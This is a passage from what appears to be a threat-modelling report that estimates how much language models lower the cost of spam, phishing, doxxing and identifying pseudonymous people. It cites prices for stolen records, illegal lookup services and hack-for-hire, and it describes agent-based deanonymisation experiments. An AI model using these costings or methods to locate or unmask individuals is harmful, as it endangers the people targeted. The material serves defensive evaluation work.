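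*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the price per token, the fragment of text by which providers charge, fell by only about 40% a year, averaged over models on sale and adjusted for their capability. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but the data on tasks covered few models and relied on a single measurement of how many tokens each one used. The cheapest model that works matters more to attackers than the market average, so the faster estimates are probably closer to the price declines they see. Those estimates may still overstate the decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out.

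Cost estimates for newly possible attacks go out of date fastest. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If only one model can reliably spot an affair in someone's email today, the cost of doing so could be very different next year. If weak models could already do it two years ago, last year's estimate is a better guide to the current cost.

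An attack that always needs the best available model may not get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models were larger and generated more reasoning text. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about electronic circuits, shows a similar pattern. Models could reliably answer nearly two-thirds of the questions for about a cent each. Answering all 150 questions with a score of 95% cost about $8, and raising the score by 3.5 points cost another $20. If the cost of finding people varies in the same way, most are cheap to find and a few are very expensive, and an attacker can skip the expensive ones.

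The disagreement over rates has little effect on the blackmailer's total. Model fees make up $200 of his $3,050. After a year, they would be $15 at Roodman and Bye's rate and $120 at Zhu's, so the total would be $2,865 or $2,970, a difference of under 4%. The time he spends writing threats affects both totals much more than the price of models does. The rate matters far more for an attack like the simulated furniture scam, where the only cost the experiment measured was the fee for each conversation.

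### Recording prices

A dollar figure alone is hard to update because it combines the number of tokens a system uses with the price the provider sets, as *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) notes in a study of robots. Evaluators should report the two separately, along with the number of calls to the model. They also need to separate input tokens from output tokens, which providers price differently. For example, a run that reads 800,000 tokens at $1.25 per million and writes 40,000 at $10 per million costs $1.40. Anyone can recalculate that cost when prices change, but they couldn't if the report gave only the total of 840,000 tokens.

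Zhu saved the web address and capture time of every price, and used one sales channel for each provider. The channel matters because one model had three prices at its release, depending on where a customer bought it. Zhu used list prices, which can be higher than what customers pay after discounts for bulk use or for text that the provider has already processed. An evaluator should record any discount an attacker could get, along with search fees, the hours of each kind of labour, the assumed wages, and the outcome of every run.

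Even a perfect record goes out of date, because nearly all of the improvement in Zhu's data came from new models. The price of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year, so someone who applies today's prices to last year's token counts will miss most of the fall in cost. They need to rerun the test on newer models, which is possible only if the evaluator kept the targets, instructions and scoring rules.

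### Common mistakes

The most obvious mistake is to count only the cost of tokens. *Ransomware 3.0* reports a run that used $0.70 of tokens, but the run started on a computer the researchers had already infected, and they did not model infection, negotiation, or payment. If those steps cost $500 per victim (an invented but modest figure), a free model would make the whole attack only about 0.1% cheaper.

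Evaluators can also leave out the time of the experts who set up the attack. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o ordinary search and reasoning tools, it found about 9 facts per person. The same model found 70 when run inside their agent, with about the same accuracy. Most of the improvement came from software that a team of researchers designed, and the fee of less than $3 does not include their time. An attacker who had to build such a system would have to pay for that work, but one who could copy it would pay almost nothing. Evaluators should report a figure for each case, since both are realistic.

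Another mistake is to treat an intermediate result, such as a click or a name, as a completed attack. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used the public Instagram posts of 200 people to generate about 18,000 phishing emails, which people and models then rated. The researchers sent none of the emails, so they measured how convincing the emails looked, not how many passwords they would have obtained. If an email cost one cent, one recipient in 200 gave up a password, and one password in 20 led to money, each success would cost $40 in emails alone.

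An intermediate result can still help estimate the cost of one step. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough, and that each email used only one or two details specific to its target. A phisher can therefore spend very little on collecting data, and an evaluator who included the cost of a full profile of every target would overestimate the cost of the attack.

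## What spam and phishing cost and earn without a model

Bulk email is the cheapest way to attack a large number of people, and the sender needs only their addresses. Researchers understand its finances unusually well because several teams have seen the business from the inside. Their figures for what mass attacks cost and earned before language models are the baseline for judging how much a model changes.

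### Twenty-eight sales

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues took over part of a working spam operation to measure how often spam leads to a sale. The operation used Storm, a botnet (a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely). A few master servers issued orders, worker machines sent the spam, and proxy machines carried messages between the servers and the workers. Any newly infected computer that others could reach over the internet became a proxy.

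The researchers infected eight of their own virtual machines with Storm, let the botnet use them as proxies, and rewrote the commands that passed through them. The worker machines still sent the same spam to the same people, but the links now led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites.

The main campaign ran for 26 days and advertised an online pharmacy that mostly sold "male-enhancement" drugs. Visitors to the researchers' copy of the site could fill a shopping cart but got an error message when they clicked to check out. The researchers counted each of these clicks as a sale, which slightly overstates sales because some buyers would have changed their minds or had their cards declined. They also removed visits from security companies and other researchers, whose software made 87% of the requests for the site's pages.

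| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 24% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 1 in 7,860 |
| Sales | 28 | 1 in 376 |

The table has no figure for messages that reached an inbox because the researchers could not see what each recipient's spam filter did, but they added their own test accounts to the mailing lists. Gmail delivered about one pharmacy message in 15,000 to the inbox, Hotmail delivered none, and a commercial filter at the researchers' university let through about one in 760. The researchers warn against using one campaign to rank the filters, but the 19-fold difference between Gmail and the commercial filter suggests how much a spammer's income depends on getting past spam filters.

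Storm also sent fake greeting cards and April Fools' jokes to trick people into installing software that added their computers to the botnet. The project's summary, CCIED's *Spamalytics*, gives one infection per 265,000 greeting cards and one per 178,000 April Fools' messages, compared with one sale per 12.5 million pharmacy messages. But an infected computer was worth much less than a sale. In 2010, sellers asked about $125 for a thousand infected American computers, so the roughly four infected by a million greeting cards would have sold for about 50 cents.

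### What a spammer can afford to pay

The 28 shopping carts totaled $2,732, or just under $98 each. Revenue was $7.86 per million messages, but with so few sales, chance alone could have moved that figure to between about $5 and $11. A spammer who advertised someone else's pharmacy kept only a commission, which Kanich and colleagues put at 40% to 50%. That commission would have been $3.10 to $3.90 per million messages, so the spammer would have lost money if sending them cost more.

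The market price for sending spam was just under $80 per million messages. At that price, the campaign would have cost about $28,000 to send and earned the spammer at most $1,400. Each success would have cost him about $1,000 and earned him a commission of less than $50.

Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. The researchers' best explanation is that its owners were sending the spam for themselves and so did not pay the market price. Their main cost would have been building and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guess took two or three good programmers. The eight proxies handled only about 1.5% of Storm's workers, so the whole network, running continuously, might have sold $3.5 million of drugs a year. Half of that would easily have paid for the programmers. The same spam could therefore make money for an attacker who had already paid the fixed costs but lose money for one who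 paid by the message.

Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues give later and more detailed prices in *The Underground Economy of Spam*. In August 2010 they obtained 16 servers belonging to another botnet, Cutwail, from the companies that hosted them. They also got a copy of a private forum where spammers did business.

| Offer on the forum | Asking price |
|---|---|
| One million email addresses | $25 to $50 |
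| Sending one million messages | $100 to $500 |
| A month's use of a botnet that can send 100 million messages a day | $10,000 (about $3.30 per million) |
| 1,000 infected computers | about $13 in Asia, $35 in Europe, $125 in the U.S. |

These are all asking prices, though the researchers think most were close to real market values because members vouched for one another and moderators expelled cheats. The rental price is about the same as the commission a million of Storm's messages would have earned. This may be a coincidence, since the two figures come from different botnets two years apart, but it is also what we would expect if competition had pushed the price of sending towards what pharmacy spam could earn. Address lists were expensive by comparison. At $25 per million addresses, a pharmacy spammer would have had to write to everyone on a list about seven times to pay for it.

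Anyone who paid $100 or more per million messages must have expected a better return than pharmacy spam offered. Phishing was the most common type of campaign on the Cutwail servers, with 16 instances to two for pharmaceuticals. A phisher who gains $200 from each account he breaks into needs only one success per two million messages to cover a price of $100 per million.

### Where the money went

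Criminals' own financial records are better evidence than asking prices. In *PharmaLeaks* (2012), McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues analysed four years of transaction logs from three programmes that ran online pharmacies and paid independent advertisers, called affiliates, for bringing in customers. The logs recorded more than $185 million in sales, though not all of them came from spam, since affiliates also manipulated search engines and posted advertisements on forums. Krebs on Security (2012), a site run by one of the paper's co-authors, reports how the programmes spent their revenue. They split each $100 a customer paid roughly as follows, with other costs calculated as the remainder.

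| Item | Share of $100 in sales |
|---|---|
| Affiliates' commission | $30 to $40 |
| Shipping | $11 to $12 |
| Card processing | $10 |
| Suppliers of the drugs | $7 |
| Other costs | $11 to $22 |
| Programme's net profit | $20 |

Advertising was the largest expense, and affiliates had to pay for botnets and address lists out of their share. Card processing was probably the easiest place to stop the business, though it looks like a minor cost. Some of the same researchers bought goods from sites advertised in spam and traced the payments. The 76 purchases for which they had transaction records went through only 13 banks, and three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

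A spammer could replace a lost web address for under a dollar and rent a new server for as little as $30 a month. Replacing a bank was much harder because few banks would knowingly take such customers, and opening an account took days or weeks of checks. Meanwhile, the pharmacy could not collect any money.

An evaluator who looked only at the table would therefore underestimate how important payment is. The cost sheet in the previous section has the same weakness, because it records what an attacker pays for each step but not how hard the step would be to replace. The sheet would be more useful with a column for how long the attacker would need to find a substitute and what he would lose in the meantime.

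Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spam therefore did about $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue, even without counting costs outside the United States. The break-even value predicts whether a mass attack will happen, but it is almost no guide to how much harm the attack will do. If a model made a marginal spam campaign slightly profitable, the campaign could cost recipients far more than it earned the spammer.

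### What phishing earns

Most estimates of what phishers steal come from surveys of victims, because phishers do not publish their earnings. Herley and Florêncio argue in *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008) that these surveys overstated losses by as much as a factor of 50.

Phishing victims are rare, so survey estimates of losses depend on very few people. In 2005, the research firm Javelin surveyed 4,000 people, about three of whom had lost money to phishing, and extrapolated from them to losses of $367 million a year. A single exaggerated answer can also distort a national total. In a survey on identity theft for the Federal Trade Commission, one person reported a loss of $485,000 that did not fit their other answers. The analysts left it out, but including it would have raised their national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion.

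Victims may also be more willing to answer. Only 26% of the people contacted for that survey took part. If victims are five times as likely to respond as everyone else, the measured rate of victimisation will be nearly five times the true rate.

Herley and Florêncio prefer to measure what people do. In an earlier study, they used a browser toolbar to monitor 436,000 people for three weeks, and 101 of them typed a password they had used elsewhere into a known phishing site. That is about 0.4% of users a year. Other researchers estimated 0.34% from visitor statistics that phishers had left exposed on their sites.

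Herley and Florêncio assume that half of the 0.37% of people actually lose control of an account. They multiply that share by 165 million American internet users and by $200, the median loss in a 2007 survey by the research firm Gartner. This gives $61 million a year, which they say could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Using the median probably makes their figure too low, because a total depends on the average loss. The average in Gartner's survey was $886, and with it the same calculation gives $270 million. They reject the average because a few exaggerated answers could have inflated it, but a few victims may really have lost a great deal. An evaluator who needs the value of a successful phishing attack should try both the median and the average, and look for evidence on the largest losses, which account for most of the difference.

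If phishers took $61 million from 165 million people, they took an average of 37 cents per user in a year, or $1.64 with the higher estimate. That money had to cover the costs of every phisher in the country. A phisher who spent a dollar researching each person on a random list would have spent more than half of even the higher amount, while competing with all the other phishers for it. The argument about dogs' names in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* depends on the same arithmetic.

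Markets for stolen accounts provide poor evidence of what thieves earn. Researchers who watched one market for seven months counted accounts with claimed balances totaling $54 million, but the sellers had supplied those figures, and the researchers could not see whether anyone bought or emptied the accounts. Herley and Florêncio, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, doubt that large sums change hands on these markets. A thief who could easily empty an account would be unlikely to sell it for a few cents on the dollar, so a low price suggests that cashing out is difficult or that the seller is cheating the buyer.

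### When phishing gets cheaper

If a model makes phishing cheaper, phishers may steal less in total, according to an argument by Herley and Florêncio that compares phishing to overfishing. Money that one phisher steals is no longer there for the next, and people who have lost money become more careful. Nobody can keep other phishers away, so newcomers arrive for as long as phishing pays better than their alternatives. More phishing increases the total stolen up to a point and then reduces it, just as a fleet that takes too many cod leaves too few to breed.

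Suppose phishers send E million batches of email a year and each batch brings in an average of 10 − E dollars. The total they steal is E(10 − E) million dollars, which peaks at $25 million when they send five million batches. New phishers keep arriving until a batch brings in no more than it costs, including the value of the phisher's time.

| Cost of a batch | Batches sent (millions) | Total stolen (millions) |
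|---|---|---|
| $8 | 2 | $16 |
| $6 | 4 | $24 |
| $4 | 6 | $24 |
| $2 | 8 | $16 |

If a new tool cuts the cost of a batch from $4 to $2, the first phishers to use it make a profit. Others copy them, and everyone sends more, until a batch earns only $2. People then receive a third more phishing emails but lose a third less money, and the phishers' earnings again only just cover their costs.

Herley and Florêncio thought that real phishing had passed its peak. Gartner estimated that 66% of people had already received a phishing email, which left few new victims. On this view, the growing volume of phishing was a sign that it paid badly.

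In the upper half of the table, though, lower costs increase the total stolen. When the cost of a batch falls from $8 to $6, the total rises from $16 million to $24 million. Herley and Florêncio allow for this case, which arises when an attack is so expensive that phishers would lose money at the level of effort that steals the most, or when something keeps newcomers out.

Targeted attacks on ordinary people are probably in this position, since hardly anyone has had a stranger research them. If a model makes such attacks cheaper, an evaluator should not assume that competition will limit the damage, at least at first. Even where competition works, it takes time. Herley and Florêncio give the example of English privateers, who raided Spanish and French ships from 1625 and made unusually high profits for about four years before competition eliminated those profits.

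Their theory also predicts that attackers will take up phishing even when it does not pay. Beginners read stories about easy money and do not know what phishing earns, so experienced phishers can sell them tools and services for more than the buyers will ever make with them. An active market in phishing tools is therefore weak evidence that phishing is profitable, and the same would be true of a market in criminal chatbots.

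### How much better writing is worth

Spammers already spent very little on writing messages, the most obvious use for a language model in bulk email. With both Storm and Cutwail, a spammer prepared one template, and the software varied details such as names and subject lines for each recipient. Cutwail's software also ran each draft through a common spam filter so that the user could adjust it until it passed.

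Suppose a writer charged $50 for Storm's pharmacy template, an invented but plausible price. Sending the campaign at the market rate of $80 per million would have cost about $28,000, so the writing would have been 0.2% of the total. At Cutwail's rental price, sending would have cost about $1,160, and the writing would have been 4%. A model that wrote the template for free would have cut the campaign's total cost by at most a factor of 1.04, according to the bottleneck formula.

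These prices are from 2008 and 2010, and an evaluator should replace them with current ones. If sending now costs a tenth of Cutwail's rental price, the writer's fee would be about 30% of the total, but eliminating it would still save only $50 on a campaign of nearly 350 million messages.

Tailoring each pill advertisement would not pay, as the comparison of Carl and Klara showed, but a better message sent to everyone could persuade more people. Storm's two infection campaigns give a rough idea of how much a new story can increase the response. Mail servers accepted the same share of both, but the April Fools' messages brought in about 50% more visits per address than the greeting cards. The date may have helped as much as the text. About 8% of visitors ran the program in both campaigns, so the new story brought more people to the site but did not make them more likely to run the program.

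That gain is useful, but a pharmacy spammer who paid the market rate needed about 20 times as many sales to break even. With better writing alone, he would have needed about 214,000 visitors instead of 10,522, buying at the same rate. People who click because a message has fooled them are probably less likely to want the pills. Phishing avoids this problem because the victim doesn't need to want a product. Better text may therefore help phishers more, though the experiments with model-written phishing described later mostly don't measure what happens after the click.

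Delivery offers more room for improvement. Cutwail's records cover 1.7 trillion attempts to send a message, of which mail servers accepted 30%. Invalid addresses caused 53% of the failures and blacklists of known spam senders another 17%, and better wording would have prevented neither. Only 3.5% of servers reported flagging the content. That figure understates the effect of wording, because many filters accept a message and then put it in the junk folder. Still, Cutwail's most successful customers had lists of valid addresses that none of its other customers were using. A model that found such addresses, or that got more mail past filters, might help a spammer more than one that wrote well.

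To test a model's effect on bulk email, an evaluator should hold the sending price fixed and measure how many messages reach an inbox, how many recipients respond, and how many responses bring in money.

How much the cost of writing matters also depends on how many people receive each text. At $80 per million messages, a $50 template costs as much as sending 625,000 messages. A spammer who sends it to hundreds of millions of people can ignore the cost of writing. A fraudster who writes to the school nurse about next week's shifts can use his message only once, so nearly all of his cost before the cash-out is the time he spends researching and writing to her.

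## What it costs to look up, investigate or expose one person without a model

An attacker who wants information about one person rarely has to do all the research himself. Data brokers sell addresses legally, criminals sell stolen records, and some will compile a doxxing file or break into an email account for a fee. If an attacker can buy what he needs, an evaluator should compare the cost of using the model with the seller's price, even if the same research would take an investigator many hours.

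### Looking someone up

Much of the American trade in personal data is legal. KrebsOnSecurity's *A Close Up Look at the Consumer Data Broker Radaris* (2024) describes a company that runs many people-search sites and will sell its information about a person to anyone. A home address costs a few dollars, according to *Brokering Safety*. Barnett (2026) warns in *Doxxing Safety Pt I*, an Electronic Frontier Foundation guide, that doxxing is hard to guard against because doxxers can often use legal means.

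Criminals sell more sensitive records at slightly higher prices. American credit bureaus hold identifying details, known as the credit header, on most adults, and a chain of companies passes these to debt collectors, insurers and the police. Criminals gained access to this chain, in some cases by stealing the identities of former police officers. A reporter for 404 Media's *The Secret Weapon Hackers Can Use to Dox Nearly Anyone in America* (August 2023) gave an automated service a name and a state. For $15, he got every American address where the target had lived, along with relatives' names, phone numbers, email addresses and driver's licence details. The service sometimes sold the Social Security number too, for $20. Another service, which KrebsOnSecurity (2023) investigated, charged $8 to $40 for a background report and took its data from hacked accounts at a broker.

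Prices in India can be far lower. For Newsreel Asia's *A Telegram Bot Is Selling Indians’ Personal Data for ₹2.50 Per Search* (2026), a reporter entered their own phone number and got passport details, national identity numbers, family records and location data, some for as little as ₹2.50, or about three U.S. cents. The article also describes a young woman who left home in Bihar after what she said was harassment by a relative. Her family had searched for ten days and gone to the police without finding her before a friend suggested the service, which gave them her exact location.

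Other sellers offer bulk data by subscription. Marjanov, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin’ Alive*, followed 1,521 Telegram channels involved in the stolen-data trade. Channels that sold passwords and data copied from infected computers charged around $40 to $70 for a week's access and $120 to $250 for a month. The price is the same however many people the buyer targets, so a $40 week costs a stalker $40 for his only target but costs a fraudster who finds 1,000 targets 4 cents each. The researchers did not check whether the data was genuine.

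Some sellers also help with choosing victims. In channels that sold personal information, file names often described the people listed as old, rich, or interested in gambling or cryptocurrency. A fraudster who can buy such a list already has a rough score for each person, so an evaluator should not assume that a fraudster without a model would have to choose victims at random.

### Insiders and the price of risk

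In Russia, people call the purchase of leaked or restricted records *probiv*. Many of the sellers are insiders, such as phone-shop employees who look up call records. In a July 2025 case, Mediazona (2025) found that four suspects had the same names as employees of the Interior Ministry department that manages the ministry's databases.

Meduza's *Too much is slipping through* (2025), a translation of an investigation by the Russian outlet Verstka, compares prices before and after a government crackdown.

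| Record | Price in 2022 | Price in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic details of a phone subscriber | $15 to $50 | from $100 |
| One month of call and message logs | up to $365 | up to $1,800 |
| Passport information | $17 | $115 to $280 |
| Border crossings | $30 | up to $400 |
| Property ownership | $25 | $30 |

Prices rose most for records that insiders take a serious risk to obtain. One seller said hardly anyone would still take the risk "for peanuts". More than 94% of defendants in these cases received only a fine, community service or probation, though the figures also include phone and online scammers. A former hospital janitor who passed on a patient's records was fined $120. But a new law allows sentences of up to ten years, and insiders seem to base their prices on the punishment they could face.

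These prices help estimate the expected cost of being caught, an item on the cost sheet that is usually a guess. If most of the rise in the price of passport information reflects the sellers' added risk, sellers charge roughly $100 more per record for taking that risk. The price a buyer pays therefore already covers the seller's risk, and an evaluator has to add only the cost of the buyer's own risk.

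The crackdown also shows that a baseline can change while the model stays the same. If a model could identify a phone's owner from public posts for $5, its cost uplift compared with the cheapest Russian lookup would have been 3 in 2022 and 20 in 2025. Exclusive sales may also make leaked data more expensive. According to www1.ru (2025), operators of lookup services bought exclusive rights to at least 20 leaked databases in the first nine months of 2025, so that they could sell the records one at a time before anyone published them.

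### What doxxing files contain

Some people will compile a file on a victim for as little as $5, according to *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame* (Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues, 2017). The researchers collected 1.7 million text files from three websites where doxxers often post, over a total of 13 weeks in 2016 and early 2017. They trained software to recognise doxxing files, partly on samples that doxxers for hire had published to attract customers. The software flagged 5,530 files, or about 0.3%, and the researchers read 464 of them.

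About 90% of these files gave an address and 61% a phone number. Around half gave an email address or information about the victim's family, and a third gave a date of birth. More damaging details were rarer, with a password in about 9% of files, a credit card number in 4%, and a Social Security number in between 2% and 3%. The researchers could not ethically investigate the victims to check all this. They did compare the postal address with the approximate location of the victim's internet connection in 36 files, and the two broadly agreed in 32.

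The victims were 22 years old on average, the youngest was ten, and 82% were male. The researchers classed 11% as gamers, 4% as hackers and 1% as celebrities, and could not classify the rest. These figures describe people whose files appeared on three mostly English-language sites, so they may not represent victims elsewhere.

Doxxers gave a reason in 132 of the files. In 68 they said they were punishing someone for wronging other people, and in 52 they wanted revenge for themselves. The rest had political motives or wanted to show off their skill. So for most of these doxxers, the value of a success is what they would be willing to pay for it, not the file's sale price.

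Zhan, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon*, interviewed 18 people in mainland China whose attackers had published their personal information. One said a former partner knew people who could buy someone's entire profile, including relatives' details, for a few thousand yuan (several hundred dollars). But most of the doxxers the interviewees described were ordinary users, such as classmates, colleagues, or strangers from a comment section. In one case, the doxxer searched for a username on other platforms, found old school photos, and used them to work out the victim's school and real name. This required no special access, so without a model, such an attack mainly takes the doxxer's time.

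Seven of the 18 tried to dox their attackers in return, but none published anything. They thought publishing would achieve little, doubted that it would deter the attacker, or worried about the law. Making the search easier would probably not have changed their minds.

### Hiring someone to break into an account

Buying access to someone's email costs far more than buying their address. In *Hack for Hire* (2019), Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues invented people with Gmail accounts, websites and associates, then posed as customers who wanted the accounts hacked. They worked with Google, which monitored the logins.

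Of the 27 services the researchers contacted, ten never replied, nine refused the job, and three appeared to be scams. Five made a real attempt, and three of those logged in. These three charged between $307 and $460 for each success, sometimes well above the advertised price. Every account required a code sent by text message as well as a password, and some services raised their price when they discovered this.

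Customers usually paid nothing if an attack failed, so the price was close to the cost per success. A new customer also had to find a service that worked. If he contacted nine services for each one that could log in, as the researchers did, and spent an hour on each, the search would add $225 to the cost of his first job, with his time valued at $25 an hour. He would not have this cost again on the next job.

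The services mostly relied on phishing. They sent each victim about ten emails, in some cases spread over as long as 25 days, and the most common type imitated a security warning from Google. Only one service took personal details from a victim's website without asking the customer for help. The researchers, playing the victims, clicked the links and in some cases supplied the login codes. Real victims were less cooperative, and Google's records suggest that the attackers entered a valid code for only 34% of the accounts where Google required one sent by text message.

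One service raised its price for breaking into a Gmail account from $123 in 2017 to $384 in October 2018. The researchers suspect that better defences and a shrinking market caused the increase. If so, much of the price covered the work of getting around Google's checks, and a model that only wrote better emails would not lower it much.

The market was also small. Google found 372 accounts that the three successful services had targeted in seven months of 2018, though it could not count people who ignored the emails. The researchers concluded that hijacking for hire did not yet threaten ordinary people on a large scale at more than $300 an account. By the same reasoning, a much lower price could put many more people at risk.

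### Private investigators

There seems to be no reliable survey of what private investigators charge, so an evaluator who uses one as a baseline should get several quotes for the exact task and record their dates. The hours an investigator needs depend heavily on the task. The experts who worked with Chen and colleagues needed only 18 minutes per person, for a task that did not involve following anyone.

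An investigator may also charge for a lookup that someone else did. Meduza reports that a retired Russian detective asked a former police colleague to look up seven people, and that she did so with her work login and, according to the court, for free. A client who paid him for several hours of investigation might have paid mostly for a lookup that took her minutes.

Other parts of an investigator's job have been harder to replace. In *AI and Spying*, Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where someone went and whom they met, from spying, which reveals what they said. Phones and credit cards have automated much of the surveillance. Spying has still required someone to listen to conversations and make sense of them, but Schneier expects AI to take over that work. An investigator's wages are therefore a reasonable baseline for the cost of finding an admission in thousands of messages,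 but a poor one for the cost of finding an address.

### Choosing a baseline

The baseline should be the method with the lowest cost per success that a realistic attacker could use. An evaluator who picks a more expensive method will exaggerate the model's effect. Suppose each attempt to find a named American's current address with a model costs $4, including the time to check the result, and 80% of attempts succeed. Each correct address then costs $5. The table compares this with three other methods, assuming that each is right 90% of the time.

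| Baseline | Cost per correct address | Cost uplift of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator, three hours at $60 an hour | $200 | 40 |
| Illegal lookup at $15 | $16.67 | 3.3 |
| People-search site at $3 | $3.33 | 0.7 |

The uplift of 40 overstates the danger from an attacker who can use the people-search site. He already pays less than the model costs, so he will ignore the model, his break-even value will stay at $3.33, and nobody new will become worth attacking. If the value of victims has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, the uplift would imply that 40 times as many people are now worth attacking.

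To apply the rule, an evaluator should first specify what the attacker knows and needs to find out, then list every way to find it out. The evaluator should record each price with its date, the method's success rate and any extra expense or time, such as the time to find an honest seller. The methods also have to produce the same result. A $15 lookup is not a baseline for an attack that depends on the name of the nurse's dog, because no credit bureau records it.

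Deciding what an attacker can realistically use takes more judgement. Anyone with a search engine can find an American people-search site, while a stalker with no criminal contacts may never hear of an illegal lookup service. But in India, people with no apparent link to crime use one. Newsreel Asia spoke to a man who had heard of the service from a friend and used it to check prospective tenants. If only some attackers can reach a cheap method, the evaluator should report an uplift for each group, because an average would not describe either group.

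Illegal services can also disappear. 404 Media's *Feds Charge Alleged ‘TLO’ Underground Data Broker* reports that in January 2024 US authorities charged a man with selling the kind of records that had cost its reporter $15. An arrest may only send customers to another seller, but if prices rise, as they did in Russia, a model becomes a more attractive substitute. An evaluator should also calculate the uplift assuming the illegal lookup is unavailable, to see how much the result depends on it.

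An attacker with a model can still buy lookups, and he will combine the two if that is cheaper. A test that gives the model only a search engine and asks it for an address may therefore overstate what the attacker would spend.

### What a lookup cannot supply

A lookup usually needs a name, a phone number or some other identifier. The blackmailer from earlier has only forum nicknames, so he must identify their owners before he can buy a lookup. Identifying the owners of his 100 accounts costs $10,000 with the investigator or $200 with the model, and either way he gets 67 names, 60 of them right. Suppose he then wants a home address for each name, and that every method of getting one gives the correct address whenever the name is right.

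| How he gets each address | Cost per correct address, investigator finds names | Cost per correct address, model finds names | Cost uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours of research at $25 an hour | $223 | $59 | 3.8 |
| Lookup at $15 | $183 | $20 | 9.1 |
| Lookup at 3 cents | $167 | $3.37 | 50 |

The model does the same work in every row, but its uplift rises from under 4 to 50 as lookups become cheaper. The bottleneck formula predicts this, because a cheap lookup removes most of the cost that the model does not affect. So in India a model adds little for an attacker who already knows a person's phone number, but it could make a very large difference to one who knows only a nickname. Models therefore pose a new danger even where addresses cost a few cents.

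Models can also find facts that aren't in any database, such as the nurse's shifts or her worries about debt. The baseline here is the time a person would need to read her posts. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) reports model fees of 14 to 18 cents per person to profile 14 volunteers from social media. A person paid $25 an hour who needed 20 minutes to build a similar profile would cost $8.33, about 50 times the model's fee. But if the attacker spent five minutes checking the model's work, the uplift would fall to about 4.

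Where nobody sells cheap lookups, a model may be able to do what a lookup service does. *Analysis of Personal Data Exposure in Thailand* (2026) estimates that an attacker could collect more than a million sensitive records from exposed documents for at most a few hundred dollars in search fees. Someone would still have to read those documents and work out which records belong to the same person, which a lookup service has already done for its customers. Without such a service, the fair baseline is the wage of a person who sorts the records by hand. A model that sorted them reliably could therefore provide a large uplift, even though the records themselves cost almost nothing.

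## Measuring what it costs a model to find and identify people

Much of the work of identifying a pseudonymous author is reading. Chen and colleagues quote a post by someone who gets stuck waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, complains about the price of "34d" in a shop, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A careful reader could infer from these details that she is a woman of 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer people's location, occupation and income from their posts with high accuracy. They also noted that the models' main advantage over a skilled person might be their cost.

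*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, a system that works through a whole account without supervision. One of its four agents plans, another downloads the user's posts, a third draws inferences and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5, and the last resolves contradictions. The 250 Reddit users in one test had each written about 860 posts and comments, averaging 42 words. Reading one account at 250 words a minute would take a person almost two and a half hours and cost $60 at $25 an hour. According to Du and colleagues, AutoProfiler is over 120 times faster than human profilers and 50 times cheaper.

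This saving covers only part of an identification. AutoProfiler lists personal attributes but does not look for the person's name, which a blackmailer would need before he could use them. The researchers left that step out partly because they thought it unethical to automate. They also could not check the inferences against the Reddit users' real attributes, because the users were pseudonymous. Instead, two of the researchers judged 1,000 inferences by hand and agreed with all those that the system had rated above 3. The system therefore seems to read about as well as a careful person, but both would be misled by a user who lied about their age.

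### Putting names to accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent can find the name of an account's owner. They needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so they chose 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and web addresses. The researchers then gave each summary to an agent that could search the web and asked it who the person was.

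In 338 runs, the agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for 86. (These figures add up to 337, one short of the total.) An attacker would have to pay for every run, at $1 to $4 each, so each correct name would cost $1.50 to $6 in fees. The fixed cost would be small, because the researchers used existing agents and simple instructions.

No investigator attempted the same accounts, so the cost for a human is an estimate. If a person needed four hours per account at $25 an hour and succeeded as often as the model, each correct name would cost $150, and the cost uplift would be between 25 and 100. An experienced investigator might lower the cost per name by giving up on hopeless accounts after ten minutes. An evaluator who wants a reliable figure should pay a few investigators to work on a sample of the accounts and let them decide when to stop.

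### Why most accounts are harder to identify

The researchers acknowledge that the test accounts were easier to identify than most. People who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, and they probably write more freely about their work. The summaries still contained employers, schools, interests and the names of acquaintances. Everyone in the test also had a public professional profile for the agent to find. The school nurse may not have one, and she may never have named her employer on the forum.

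Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on real anonymised data. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and the researchers ran the agent on the 33 who had discussed their past research. As far as they could tell, it identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, and it refused or gave no answer for the other 22. At the same $1 to $4 a run, each correct name would have cost between $3.70 and $15. If they had run the agent on all 125 and found the same nine people, each correct name would have cost $14 to $56, so selecting the scientists who had discussed their research cut the cost by almost three quarters. These scientists were probably easier to find than the nurse, because scientists publish papers under their own names.

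Nobody knows what share of ordinary pseudonymous accounts an agent could identify. The next table shows how the results for 1,000 accounts would change if that share were lower than in the Hacker News test, assuming the agent named the wrong person as often as it did there.

| Share of accounts correctly identified | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision | Fees per correct name |
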